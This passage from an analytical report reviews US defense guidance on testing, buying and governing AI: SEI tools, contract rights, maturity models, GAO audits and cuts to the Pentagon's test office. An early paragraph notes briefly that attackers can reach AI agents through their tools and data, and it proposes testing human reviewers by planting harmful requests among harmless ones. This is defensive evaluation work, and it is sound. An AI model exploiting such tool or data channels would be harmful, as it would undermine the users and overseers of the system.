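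Tabassi and colleagues recommend trials in realistic settings, monitoring after deployment and borrowing methods from older sciences of measurement. Psychologists ask whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure and whether its results predict behavior outside the laboratory. An evaluator could check whether scores predict reliability by testing several agents, supervising their work for three months and seeing whether those with the best scores were the most reliable. The workshop account reports expert opinion and contains no such experiment. Field trials are expensive, and the participants doubted that research grants alone could support the independent evaluators who would run them.

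Security tests also have to cover more than the model. Agents that do well on model safety tests often fail when red teams attack the whole system, because an attacker can also attack through the tools and data the agent uses. Testing each agent separately may miss problems that arise only when several work together.

Evaluators need to test human oversight separately. If an agent takes 1,000 actions in an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to review each, reviewing them all will take more than eight hours. The agency could require approval only for serious actions, such as disconnecting a server, and have the agent log the rest. Tabassi and colleagues want such logs to include the options an agent considered and its reasons, without overwhelming the reviewer with detail. Evaluators could test this arrangement by planting a few harmful requests among hundreds of harmless ones and counting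 how many the reviewer stops in time.

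## Guidance on buying AI and judging an organization's readiness

An agency that buys a model can run the tests described so far only if its contract allows them. It needs access to the model and suitable data, and needs both again each time the model changes. A contract written for ordinary software may provide neither. The SEI has therefore also written advice for AI buyers and for leaders deciding whether their organization is ready for AI.

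### What the contract has to cover

In US defense contracts, the government's rights in software generally depend on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for everything, it can usually change the software and pass it to another company. If the supplier paid, the government's rights are much more limited. Rights in a trained model are harder to divide up. Suppose an army unit provides 50,000 aerial photographs, and a contractor pays people to mark the vehicles in them, then trains a detector starting from a general image model it built with its own money. The unit still has its photographs, but unless the contract covers the subject, it may have no right to the markings or the training code, both of which another company would need to retrain the detector.

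The unit will probably have to retrain the model at some point because of drift. O'Hearn and Smith (2026), in *Transforming Acquisition for Speed, Agility, and Effectiveness*, expect retraining to be especially hard with classified data, because an agency must quickly get people and computers that can handle it. If only the original vendor can do the work, it can charge more or less what it likes.

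Agencies can easily overlook the access they need for testing. If a vendor delivers only the final answer, "truck" or "no truck," the agency can't use the distance-based drift alarm described earlier. With a hosted LLM, the agency may see only the text it returns.

A model's performance can also change after delivery, through drift or because the vendor of a hosted model replaces it with a new version, so a single acceptance test at delivery is not enough. But repeated tests will sometimes fail a detector that meets the requirement. Suppose a contract requires the detector to find at least 90% of vehicles, and the agency checks this every three months on 400 fresh examples. A detector whose true rate is 92% will fall below 90% in about 6% of these checks by chance. Over two years, or eight checks, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least once. It would be fairer to follow a first failure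 with a larger test and apply penalties only if the detector fails that one too.

### Advice from the 2025 workshop

In 2025 the SEI held a workshop on acquiring AI and integrating it into national security work. O'Hearn, Smith and their SEI colleague Rita Creel published an edited list of ten practices that participants had found useful. The right-hand column applies these practices to the hypothetical purchase of a tool that answers aircraft mechanics' questions from repair manuals.

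| Practice | For the mechanics' tool |
|---|---|
| Start with a mission need | Find out why mechanics lose time, since a better index might be enough |
| Select data | Use the manuals for the aircraft on this base |
| Prepare data | Repair scanned pages with missing text |
| Manage data | Keep secret manuals out of a database that everyone can search |
| Ask how the model works | Have the vendor explain its training data and update schedule |
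| Prioritize trustworthy systems | Require a warning when the tool is not working properly |
| Choose modular systems | Make sure that another company's model could replace this one |
| Run a pilot before issuing a contract | Let a few mechanics use the tool on real repairs |
| Build in feedback and human oversight | Give mechanics a way to report wrong answers, and pay someone to read the reports |
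| Plan for failure | Keep the printed manuals up to date |

Much of this guidance repeats the eleven practices of 2019. The main addition is the advice on vendors and pilots, which reflects the fact that agencies now often buy finished models they had no part in training.

Participants advised buyers to disregard any system that its vendor describes as opaque or a black box, and to expect vendors to explain how a model makes decisions. Taken literally, this advice would rule out every LLM, because even the developers can't trace how one arrives at a particular answer. O'Hearn and Smith say that vendors can give the necessary information without revealing intellectual property, which suggests a less strict requirement. Vendors can describe where the training data came from, what the model does badly and when it will change. Buyers can reasonably refuse to deal with vendors that won't provide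 this information.

The advice on choosing a type of AI also calls for some caution. O'Hearn and Smith suggest that a chatbot may be a poor way to look up military doctrine, partly because LLMs carry a lot of irrelevant information and respond slowly. That may be true of a particular product, but models have improved so quickly that general judgments about them soon go out of date. A buyer would learn more by trying two or three candidates on 50 real questions.

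O'Hearn and Smith call the list a starter set and do not report the results of purchases that followed it, so it is best treated as a summary of experience. Buyers of commercial products can also consult a procurement standard that the engineering body IEEE published in 2025.

### Trying a system before paying for it

A pilot before the contract did not fit the Pentagon's older buying rules, which it designed for hardware and built around a few major reviews. Since 2020, programs have been able to use the Software Acquisition Pathway instead. It expects a program to show that its software works for real users within a year of first committing development money, and in March 2025 the defense secretary made it the preferred route for software. Some offices have changed less than the rules did. SEI staff have seen teams paste an old, highly detailed requirements document into the pathway's short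 form, which defeats its purpose. Whether the pathway is also sufficient for AI is the question behind Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is the US Government Acquisition Framework Ready for Artificial Intelligence?*

In *Augmenting Intelligence*, Carol Smith (2025) describes how to run a trial of an AI product. The future users get a short introduction, then try their main tasks in their usual workplace. The vendor can supply a prototype, as long as it gives a realistic experience of those tasks. Users should be able to interpret the output and notice when the system is going wrong. If they can't, the buyer drops the product and tries the next one. Smith also lists questions for the vendor, including how it trained the model, what safety controls exist and how the buyer can test them, and whether an expert could retrain the tool after a policy change.

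The institute once did a small experiment of this kind with a system that had learned to identify tanks in a lush landscape, and it was not useful for finding tanks in a desert. Smith gives no scores, but the example shows why a vendor's demonstration on its own pictures is weak evidence of how well a system will work on the buyer's.

The National Contract Management Association's *Practical Advice for Acquiring Artificial Intelligence* also recommends "try before you buy" methods and competitions in which bidders demonstrate their technology on agency data. An agency that does this should hold back part of its data for testing. If bidders have seen all the test examples, they can tune their models to them, and the company that does the most tuning may get the best score.

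A trial with users is much better at revealing that a tool is confusing or useless than at revealing rare errors, which may not occur in a few days and which users who like the tool may stop looking for. Smith says that the guidance is unsuitable for extremely high-risk systems such as robots and weapons. That limit is sensible, but it excludes some of the purchases for which the Pentagon most needs help. Smith also writes that a new AI system is unlikely to affect cybersecurity directly. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by the institute's own AI response team that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities, and a buyer would be wise to ask for a security test as well as a user trial.

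### Deciding whether a task suits an LLM

Buying offices can also use LLMs themselves, since much of their work is reading and writing long documents. In 2023, Stephany Bellomo and four SEI colleagues wrote a white paper on how technical leads and program managers could decide which tasks to give LLMs. The paper presents sample tasks, common concerns and ways to reduce them, and works through two examples, according to OODA Loop's *Assessing LLM Opportunities and “Highly Consequential” LLM Use Cases*, which reprints the paper's opening.

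The method for evaluating the concern that an LLM will be wrong is to consider how much time and effort a user would need to notice a wrong answer, and what would happen if the user acted on it.

| | Errors are easy to find | Errors are hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| **Small consequences** | The best place to start | Acceptable if nobody later relies on the result for something important |
| **Large consequences** | Possible, if someone always makes the check | The worst choice |

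One suitable task for an LLM is drafting a request for information, in which an agency asks companies what they could offer before it decides what to buy. Suppose a contract specialist needs four hours to write 20 questions alone. If an LLM produces a draft in a minute and the specialist spends an hour deleting weak questions and adding missing ones, the agency saves about three hours. It risks very little, because a bad question is obvious to anyone who knows the subject, and one that slips through will only draw puzzled replies from a few companies.

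An LLM is unsuitable for checking whether a contractor's code follows the required design rules if the program office expects it to find every violation. Suppose there are 400 files and a person needs 15 minutes to check each one, or 100 hours in total. If the LLM flags violations in 12 files, an engineer can confirm those in three hours, but someone would need another 97 hours to check the other 388 for violations it missed. The office saves no time unless it skips those files, and then it may accept a system with a serious flaw.

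The same LLM could still be useful on that code if engineers were going to read all 400 files anyway, because checking its 12 warnings would add little extra work. So whether the LLM is useful depends on what people will do with its output as well as on the task.

Whether users can catch an LLM's mistakes also depends on their experience, and those who would save the most time often can't. In one of the institute's sample tasks, a new acquisition specialist asks an LLM for an overview of the relevant federal regulations. If the overview leaves out a rule that an experienced colleague would notice at once, the newcomer has no way of knowing that the rule exists.

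Neither question covers how often the LLM is wrong, which matters just as much. Robert, Ozkaya and Schmidt warn in *Transforming Software Engineering and Software Acquisition with Large Language Models* that accuracy may be lower for work with few public examples. For instance, there is plenty of good open-source code but little good public documentation of software architecture. Many military documents are not public, so an office should measure the error rate on its own material before it decides.

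The risk of disclosure can rule out using an LLM before an office weighs anything else, because the office can't give secret or proprietary documents to an LLM on a company's computers, even if its errors would be harmless.

### Checking documents against the rules

Defense programs produce a long chain of documents that are supposed to agree. *Accelerating Software Acquisition Using Generative AI for Regulatory Compliance*, a set of slides by Robert, Olea and colleagues (2025), gives an example from software safety. Policies and standards lead to safety requirements for a system, which engineers break down into requirements for each piece of software. They then collect test results to show that the software meets those requirements. An error can enter at any step. Comparing 20 policy documents with 50 program documents means checking 1,000 pairs, and teams still do much of this by reading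 and searching for keywords.

The SEI began testing whether LLMs could help. The accompanying paper, *Accelerating Software Acquisition Using Generative AI for Regulatory Compliance* (Robert, Olea and Hindka, 2025), divides the problems into three types.

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incompleteness | Something required is missing | A test report covers ordinary functions but has no safety tests |
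| Inconsistency | The same term has different meanings | "Resiliency" means resisting hackers in one document and surviving faults in another |
| Discrepancy | Two statements conflict | The requirement is 5 milliseconds, but the design allows 50 |

The researchers wrote more than 100 statements to compare with public software-safety standards from the DoD and NASA. They made most of the statements free of problems so they could see how often a model raised a false alarm. People had to review every statement to confirm whether it contained a problem. The researchers then tried ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 online and other models on their own computers.

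Instructions made a large difference. When the researchers left the definitions of the three types out of the prompt, the answers varied widely, and a user had to read them several times to work out what kind of problem they described. Some models detected subtle conflicts such as mismatched units, while others detected only blatant ones.

The evidence Robert and colleagues present does not establish their conclusion that LLMs already improve on the accuracy and efficiency of traditional methods. They give no accuracy figures, describe no comparison with human reviewers, and list experiments to measure time saved and errors found as future work. They have shown that the idea is worth testing properly. The models they used are well behind today's, so new tests would probably give better results.

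A proper test would report both recall, the share of real problems that the model finds, and precision, the share of its warnings that are right. Suppose a test set has 120 statements, 30 of them with problems, and a model gives 40 warnings, of which 24 are right. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 60%. If a real set of documents has 1,000 statements and only 10 problems, a model with the same recall and the same rate of false alarms on sound statements would find 8 of the problems but also raise about 176 false alarms. Fewer than one warning in 20 would be right. As with the missile launchers, a test set in which problems are common makes the tool look better than it is.

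The researchers would rather have the LLM miss a minor issue than invent one and send a team looking for a problem that doesn't exist. In terms of Bellomo's two questions, this preference is debatable. An analyst can dismiss a false alarm by comparing two passages, especially if the tool quotes both, as the researchers intend, but a missed problem stays hidden. The preference makes sense while people still read everything themselves, but it would be dangerous if an office started to rely on the tool and cut its human reviewers.

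Acquisition staff told the researchers that plans and design documents often agree with one another while the code does something else, which even a perfect comparison of documents would miss. Robert and colleagues accept that the method has to extend to code. They also kept sensitive material out of the tests because the online services could not protect it, so the results are little evidence of how the models handle the documents that programs most need to check.

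### The Capability Maturity Model

Advice on buying a single AI system doesn't help much if the organization has nobody to monitor it afterward. The SEI usually judges a whole organization with a maturity model, which describes a series of levels and the practices needed to reach each one.

The institute began the first of these in 1986, after the government asked for a way to assess software contractors. Watts Humphrey, who had come from IBM, led the early work, and the SEI published the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) in 1991. The model had five levels. At the first, success depended on individual talent and effort. At the second, a project could repeat what had worked before. The third required a standard process across the organization, the fourth required measuring that process, and the fifth required continually improving it. To reach a level, an organization had to meet every requirement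 of that level and the levels below, so it could not make up for poor testing with excellent planning.

There is some evidence that this worked. In 1994 SEI researchers led by James Herbsleb collected results from 13 organizations that had used the model to improve their work. The median gain in productivity was 35% a year, and the median return was about five dollars for every dollar spent. But only some of the 13 supplied each figure, and they were not a random sample, so organizations with disappointing results may be missing. In 2000 Donald Harter and two colleagues published a stronger study of 30 software products, though all came from one company that took the model seriously. Products made with more mature processes had fewer defects, and the savings from better quality outweighed the extra effort.

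James Bach, a software tester, argued in 1994 that the model gave too much weight to process and none to people, and that it encouraged companies to pursue a higher level instead of better software. He pointed out that some of the most successful software companies of the time would have received the lowest rating. Companies could end up concentrating on paperwork because an assessor can check in a few minutes that a company has a written review procedure, but would need weeks to find out whether its reviews catch mistakes. A contractor that must have a level 3 rating to bid on a contract has a strong reason to produce the procedure.

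Both sides could be right. A company that adopts the practices to reduce defects may well succeed, while one that only wants the certificate may get little else, and an average across companies would hide the difference.

Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), a successor to the SEI's first maturity model, combined several related models in 2000. The professional association ISACA now owns it. ISACA's *CMMI AIM Provides Path for Responsible AI Integration* describes AI-specific material for all 31 of CMMI's practice areas, so CMMI now competes with the SEI's newest maturity model.

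### Eight dimensions and five levels

The SEI and the consulting company Accenture released the AI Adoption Maturity Model in June 2026. Ipek Ozkaya led its development. The model assesses whether an organization can perform and sustain particular practices in eight areas, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU's Software Engineering Institute and Accenture Release New Framework To Help Organizations*. The questions in the table illustrate what an assessor might want to know.

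| Dimension | A question an assessor might ask |
|---|---|
| Organizational strategy | Which problems does the organization want AI to solve? |
| Workforce and culture | Do employees know when to doubt the system? |
| Workflow re-engineering | Has anyone changed the work around the tool? |
| Risk and governance | Who can stop a system that is doing harm? |
| Data | Can the organization find and use the data it owns? |
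| Engineering | Does a team test more than accuracy? |
| Operations | Who notices if performance falls? |
| Ecosystem | Could the organization change vendors? |

The five levels are exploratory, implemented, aligned, scaled and future-ready. An assessment gives the organization a baseline, which its leaders can use to decide which gaps to close first. The division into eight areas is useful because an overall level could hide a serious weakness. For example, even a company with a high average has an urgent problem if it has good data and talented engineers but nobody monitors its deployed systems.

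Other groups had already published similar models.

| Model | Structure | Levels or stages |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE's *AI Maturity Model* (2024) | Six pillars | Initial, adopted, defined, managed, optimized |
| MIT CISR, a business research center | Four stages | The last is "AI future ready" |
| SEI and Accenture, 2026 | Eight dimensions | Exploratory, implemented, aligned, scaled, future-ready |

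MITRE, which like Carnegie Mellon runs research centers for the government, used level names very close to those of the old CMM. In the top stage of the MIT CISR model, which 7% of the enterprises it studied had reached, AI is embedded in all decision-making. That may be a reasonable goal for an online retailer, but an intelligence agency might have good reasons to keep AI out of some decisions, and the first piece of advice from the SEI's own workshop was that AI may not be the best solution. A maturity scale for adoption can push leaders to use more AI, because using less looks less mature. Ozkaya seems aware of this danger in Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, and says that leaders need to decide what they want from AI as well as find out what it can do.

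### How the SEI and Accenture built it

The developers interviewed more than two dozen executives and surveyed nearly 600 practitioners. They also reviewed more than 100 existing models and efforts, three dozen of them in depth. They found that the existing models often lacked measurable criteria, adapted poorly to rapid changes in AI and defined practices inconsistently. They then tried the new model in several Fortune 500 companies and revised it. The first trial, called "pilot zero," was in Accenture's own IT organization, according to *What It Takes to Scale AI*, from the training company Ascendient Learning.

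Ascendient Learning reports that a lack of technology rarely held organizations back. Many had strong technical skills but had not worked out how AI would fit into people's daily work. This is consistent with the mismatch study, in which capable data scientists and software engineers failed because they hadn't shared information with each other.

A head of AI at Bosch Global Software Technologies, which took part in a pilot, said the assessment gave the company a baseline and helped it set priorities. This is good evidence that a large company found the assessment useful. He also said it "validated that we were progressing in the right direction," but an assessment cannot establish that, since a high score shows only that the company follows the model's recommendations.

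The interviews and survey have the same limit. They can show which practices experienced people consider important, and 600 responses is a respectable number for that, but they can't establish that an organization at level 4 gets more from AI, or has fewer failures, than one at level 2. No study of outcomes has appeared yet, which is unsurprising for a model released in June 2026. A useful study would assess perhaps 50 organizations, follow them for two years, and compare the results of those that moved up a level with the results of those that didn't. It would also have to control for wealth, because having more money can help a company both reach a higher level and get better results.

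The evidence is even more limited for defense and intelligence agencies. Carnegie Mellon says the model supports their needs, but the pilots it describes were in companies. A company can measure its return in dollars, while an agency might care more about whether a warning arrives in time. Agencies also face classification rules and hiring limits that a Fortune 500 company doesn't. A pilot in even one agency would help show which of the eight areas need changing.

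Verdict, a business news site, reports that Accenture brought experience from more than 11,000 advanced AI projects to the work, which the SEI could not have matched alone. But Accenture sells consulting, so it could benefit when an assessment finds gaps that a client might pay to fix. Nothing suggests that this interest distorted the model. Still, the SEI's value to the government depends on its independence from vendors, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing than another pilot by the two partners.

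The old complaint about paperwork could apply to the new model too. The Software Engineering Institute calls it "structured, yet agile," but whether it stays agile will depend on how people use the ratings. A company that assesses itself in private gains nothing by cheating. If the Pentagon required bidders to reach a certain level, as it did with the CMM, companies would again have an incentive to produce documents for the assessor.

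### The claim that 95% of companies see little or no return

Carnegie Mellon said in its announcement of the model that 95% of companies report little or no return from AI and only 8% have scaled it across the enterprise. The announcement links to outside pages for both figures but does not say who collected the data or how.

The first figure most likely goes back to a July 2025 report from NANDA, a project at MIT, famous for finding that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. NANDA's researchers drew on interviews at 52 organizations, 153 survey responses from senior leaders and a review of more than 300 public AI projects. This evidence shows that many early projects disappointed their owners, but it is a weak basis for a percentage about companies in general. The researchers also looked for a measurable effect on profit and loss, so a tool that saved every employee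 an hour a week could count as a failure if nobody could find the savings in the accounts.

If that is the source, the figure is also more than a year old and describes only generative AI, while the new model covers all AI. The two figures support the argument for the model less well than they seem to, because neither shows that a more mature organization would have earned more. If 8% of companies have scaled AI and only 5% see a real return, at least 3% have scaled it without much benefit, though the figures probably come from different groups of companies and may not be comparable.

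## How far the practices have been taken up

The AI Adoption Maturity Model has at least had trials in several companies. There is less public evidence that anyone uses most of the SEI's other AI work, and it is easy to mistake guidance that many people have read for guidance that has changed how a program works. Four tests help to tell them apart:

1. **Published:** outsiders can read the guidance or download the tool.
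2. **Tried:** a program, agency or company has used it in its own work.
3. **Required:** a policy or contract obliges somebody to use it.
4. **Effective:** somebody has shown that it reduces failures.

The tests generally get harder to pass, though a tool can work well without being mandatory, and a rule can require something useless. The table shows the highest test that each of the SEI's main products has passed, according to public evidence.

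| Product | Highest test passed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven practices and three pillars | Published | Papers and talks |
| Mismatch descriptors and TEC | Published | A free tool, based on interviews about real systems |
| MLTE | Tried | An Army AI center used it to develop models |
| Quality model for ML components | Published | A survey of 22 practitioners |
| Portend | Published | Open-source tools |
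| Hazard analysis for LLM systems | Published | A worked example |
| Trust guidebook | Published | Soldiers tried the trust center's questionnaire, not the guidebook |
| Advice on evaluating LLMs | Published | British tests resemble it but may not have drawn on it |
| Disclosure of AI flaws | Tried | Notices to OpenAI, Google and other vendors |
| Ten practices for AI buyers | Published | Workshop participants' experience |
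| AI Adoption Maturity Model | Tried | Pilots in companies |

Some of these placements may be too low, because agencies don't publish everything they use. Still, there is no public evidence that any product in the table is mandatory or has reduced failures. Evidence on both points eventually appeared for the old CMM, but Harter's study of its effect on defects came nine years after the SEI published the model. It is too early to expect such evidence for MLTE, which dates from 2023, or for a maturity model released in June 2026. The eleven practices have been available since 2019, so newness is a weaker explanation for their lack of evidence.

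### Named users

The clearest named user of MLTE is the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center in Pittsburgh, which helped create it. The center develops models, but neither Lewis nor Maffey and colleagues name a fielded system whose model went through MLTE. Lewis planned to work with policy offices on department-wide rules for passing test information from contractors to government testers, which suggests that the developers did not expect a free tool to spread on its own.

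No weapons program has been publicly named as a user of the trust guidebook. The soldiers in the trials by Mezzacappa and colleagues helped test the trust center's ways of measuring trust, not a program office's use of the guidebook to build a weapon.

The SEI may have had more influence through documents that other offices publish. Smith (2022), in *DoD Responsible AI (RAI) Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, says the SEI's own responsible-AI efforts include guidelines and worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. She also says the AI Division was supporting the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) "with multiple workplans," but does not describe them. If SEI staff helped write the CDAO's guidance, their ideas could be in wide use without the institute's name on them. Outsiders cannot measure how often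 this has happened.

### Two imaginary programs

Defense programs must follow many written rules, which are the natural place to look for required practices. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, by Lugo and Davis of Purdue University (2026), examines the rules around the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's preferred route for software, and lists 20 documents that a program office might need. They range from department instructions to a White House Office of Management and Budget memo on buying AI. None is an SEI publication.

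Lugo and Davis invented two hypothetical programs and traced each through the pathway's planning phase, in which a team writes its strategies for testing, security, data and support. Following real programs instead would have taken years and required access to internal files.

The first program was an AI system that combined camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets, with a person making the final decision. It had to run on computers near the front, where connections are poor. The second was ordinary software that worked out fuel-efficient flight plans from aircraft data, airspace restrictions and weather. Both programs followed the same rules, so a gap that mattered only for the targeting system probably came from its use of AI, not from the rules being vague in general.

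For each of five concerns, the researchers scored the support that the documents gave the targeting program:

- **Explicit** meant that a document gave a direct order, assigned a role, set a trigger for a decision or specified what a plan must contain.
- **Partial** meant that relevant guidance existed but was too general for different teams to apply it consistently.
- **Absent** meant that there was no meaningful guidance at that point.

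| Concern | Score | What the documents cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | Protecting data and planning for rights | Data sources, label quality and the data needed for retraining |
| Testing | Explicit | Testing uncertain behavior under varied conditions | Little, if the team finds the supplemental guidance |
| Security and traceability | Partial | Security over the system's whole life | A record linking each release to its data, model and software |
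| Lifecycle management | Partial | Monitoring and control of updates | How to detect drift, and when to retrain or approve the system again |
| Human oversight | Partial | Accountability and limits on use | A required review of whether people can override the system |

Nothing scored "absent," and the same documents were generally sufficient for the flight planner on all five concerns. For data, for example, the flight-planning team mainly needs access to a weather feed that already has an owner and an update schedule. The targeting team, however, has to decide who labels the training images, how to check the labels and which version to keep for retraining, and the rules do not cover what it should record.

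Even the one "explicit" score depends on supplemental guidance from the CDAO. The core instructions call for continuous, automated testing but give less guidance on how to set a passing standard for a model whose performance varies with conditions. The controls for AI mostly exist, but they are scattered among supplemental documents that program offices may overlook or interpret differently.

Suppose two offices buy the same truck detector. One finds the CDAO guidance and the OMB memo, and its contract requires drift checks and a new test after each retraining. The other follows only the core instructions and treats a retrained model as a routine software update. Both could reasonably believe they had followed the pathway, but only the first would be likely to notice if retraining made the detector worse at dusk.

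The SEI's recommendations address many of the gaps. Practice 6, from 2019, calls for a record linking each output to its model and data. MLTE's negotiation card includes a question about how the training data was labeled, and Portend helps a team choose a drift alarm. Free methods therefore exist for filling several of the gaps, but the core rules do not require programs to use them or an equivalent.

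Lugo and Davis propose a separate AI branch of the pathway. Programs in it would have to attach an annex on their training and test data, define triggers for retraining and for returning to an earlier version, and record what went into each release. These requirements would help an office that doesn't know what to ask for. They could also produce more paperwork of the kind that critics of the CMM disliked, because a team could comply with a poorly chosen retraining trigger.

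The scores are less certain than the table suggests, because one person, the author with defense-acquisition experience, assigned them all. There is no measure of how far a second expert would have agreed. When SEI researchers sorted quality attributes, their agreement was only moderate. The main conclusion is more certain, because any reader can check whether a particular instruction sets a trigger for retraining. The method also examines only the rules, and in practice an office may do much more than the rules require, or less.

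### What the auditors found

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the DoD had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI and no timeline for writing any. The department agreed to produce the guidance. By May 2025 the CDAO had a draft decision aid under internal review, and GAO considered its recommendation only partially addressed. The delay also held up guidance from the Army, Navy and Air Force, which had each said that they would update or write their own after the CDAO issued its strategy.

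GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reviews 13 AI purchases at four agencies, along with 44 contracts and agreements. Four of the purchases were military: Maven, which finds potential targets in imagery; Project Linchpin, which provides the Army with AI infrastructure and testing; Cyclops, which improves targeting for a new combat vehicle; and NIPRGPT, a chatbot that the Air Force provides across the department. GAO does not mention SEI tools in its accounts of these programs.

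The DoD first funded Maven without well-defined requirements so that it could get new capabilities quickly. Officials later found that without such requirements they could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables, and they began to add metrics and performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts. They also gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before making larger commitments. These changes are close to what the SEI advises, but GAO presents them as lessons Maven's staff learned from experience. Maven began in 2017, two years before the SEI published its eleven practices.

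Later buyers had more guidance available, yet officials at all four selected agencies told GAO they had to work out how to buy AI on their own. None of the agencies systematically recorded lessons from its purchases. At the Federal Emergency Management Agency, for example, staff found that a model for assessing disaster damage had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected more errors in regions unlike its training images. They told the vendor about these problems but did not record them for colleagues who might use the same contract elsewhere.

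GAO chose its 13 cases for variety, so they cannot show how common these problems are. GAO also did not ask whether officials had read the SEI's advice. The cases do show that publishing a practice is weak evidence that officials have adopted it, because an official can spend months rediscovering a practice that has been free online for years.

Some general practices have come closer to being required than any SEI product has. The OMB memo says agencies should be able to monitor an AI system regularly, and that independent evaluations should use data the vendor cannot see. An agency could follow this advice using MLTE, another tool or a spreadsheet. The memo also directed agencies to update their own policies by December 29, 2025.

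### Inside highly regulated programs

In *Observations in Establishing AI Practices in Highly Regulated Environments*, Morales, Reynolds and colleagues at the SEI (2025) report similar problems in several large, well-funded AI efforts that they watched over a number of years. The work took place in settings with secure rooms, isolated computers and limits on what people may discuss. The team does not name the programs.

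The models had little or no testing for unwanted results. Test sets consisted mainly of examples that the model was supposed to find, and often left out everything else. If all 500 images in a test contain a truck, a detector that labels every image "truck" scores 100%. On 10,000 images from the field, of which 100 contain trucks, the same detector would raise 9,900 false alarms. Morales and colleagues also saw no tests of models as part of the larger systems they were meant to join.

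The programs also lacked persistent monitoring of deployed models and a process for retraining them. Teams concentrated on getting a model into service and left later work to others. Security rules covered malware and flaws in code but not the training data or the model's performance in the field.

A lack of good advice explains only part of this. Secrecy rules kept some developers from talking to the people who would operate their models, and time limits prevented adequate testing. A developer may know that practice 7 calls for user feedback and still not have permission to speak to a user. Changing the rules might help in such cases, where another guidebook would not.

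Morales and colleagues believe that established methods can overcome the obstacles if organizations also change their policies. They do not say how many programs they observed or how many had each problem, and they have not reported whether any program improved. But their account is the most direct public evidence of what happens in such programs, and it suggests that even well-funded teams had not adopted some of the most basic practices.

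### A smaller test office and a push for speed

Demand for evaluation also depends on who asks for the results. One of the main Pentagon offices that ask for them is the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees trials of weapons under realistic conditions. In a May 27 memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that redundant and nonessential work at the office was slowing the delivery of weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the order would cut the office from 94 people to 46.

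A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its list. With 46 people, the office would have nearly four programs per person, counting administrative staff. The officers who assess programs said they had been given more programs, or programs outside their expertise, and that the risk of soldiers getting weapons with undocumented shortfalls had increased. They also worried that the military services might use a faster buying route to avoid some tests. Most of these weapons are not primarily AI systems, but an AI system that needs unusual tests will be assessed less well if its officer has no time or has never worked with one.

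The cuts also affected the Institute for Defense Analyses, which analyzes test data for the office and runs a research center with the same legal status as the SEI. A stop-work order on its support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and CBS News reported that the institute's leaders had decided to reduce its workforce. Like the SEI, the institute depends on continued demand from government sponsors for its analysis.

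In January 2026 Hegseth directed the department to become an "AI-first" force and described military AI as a race. That order gives program managers more reason to field a system this year than to spend three months looking for its faults.

The Department of Defense published a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems in February 2025 and one on testing autonomous systems that September. The February guidebook includes calibrated trust among the things to test. Calibrated trust is also the subject of the SEI's trust center, but the department may have got the idea elsewhere. The Pentagon's office for developmental testing considers comprehensive testing of AI unrealistic but still calls evaluation crucial.

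The long, separate test at the end of development may be disappearing. Gaydon and Barrett (2026), who help lead the Army's test command, concede in *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign* that its testing "costs too much and takes too long." They want to replace the sequence of contractor, developmental and operational tests with continuous evaluation. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that the department considers modern testing crucial to faster delivery but needs to update its policies to support it. This shift could increase demand for repeatable tests like MLTE's and reduce demand for slower studies.

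There are good reasons to deploy updates quickly. In CSET's *Outpaced*, a 2026 report on the government's security approvals for software, Katherine Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because critical fixes were waiting for approval. One person's belief is weak evidence of what caused the deaths, and security approval is different from testing a model. But delay clearly has drawbacks. In the earlier drone example, retraining raised detection in blurred images from 84.5% to 87.9%. If approval takes six months and the unit flies past 1,000 vehicles at dusk in that time, it will miss about 34 that the new model would have found. Rerunning the four tests might take a day, and it is worth waiting that long to find out whether retraining has broken something else.

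### Criticisms of the effort

Most of what the public knows about the SEI's AI tools comes from the SEI and its partners. The praise for MLTE, for instance, appears in a presentation by one of its developers and concerns a user that helped build it. Developers are usually the first to test a new tool, though, and outsiders rarely have the necessary access. The SEI's partners have also published unflattering results. The Army laboratory, for example, concluded that its questionnaire might not measure trust clearly. That is a reason to believe the partners report honestly, but it doesn't replace an independent comparison. Another federally funded center could do one, since it would have similar access to sensitive data and no stake in the SEI's tools.

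Secrecy makes this harder to judge. To choose its four military cases, GAO worked with officials who had a classified list of more than 200 AI activities in the department. Some of those programs may have used SEI tools for years, so the lack of named users is only weak evidence that there are none. But outsiders can't tell unpublished successes from unpublished failures, so they can't count them in the institute's favor. Without naming users, the SEI could publish totals such as how many programs used MLTE last year and how many faults it caught before delivery.

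A more practical objection is that programs facing deadlines set aside advice when the adviser has no authority. Maven put speed ahead of requirements, and the programs that Morales and colleagues watched ran out of time for testing. The SEI can't order a program to wait, and if it could, program managers might hide problems that they would tell an adviser about. Buyers can use their authority instead, as they did with the CMM. An office could write a contract that requires the vendor to deliver its test code and results along with the model, without waiting for a new branch of the pathway.

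The objection most likely to grow in importance is that component testing assumes a defined task. A team can write a passing condition for a truck detector because everyone knows what the detector is for. NIPRGPT's users might ask it to shorten a memo, explain a regulation or write code, and no single negotiation card could cover every use. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist. *AI Forge*, a 2026 guide to a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, adds that today's fixed benchmarks do not credibly predict how AI agents will perform in real use.

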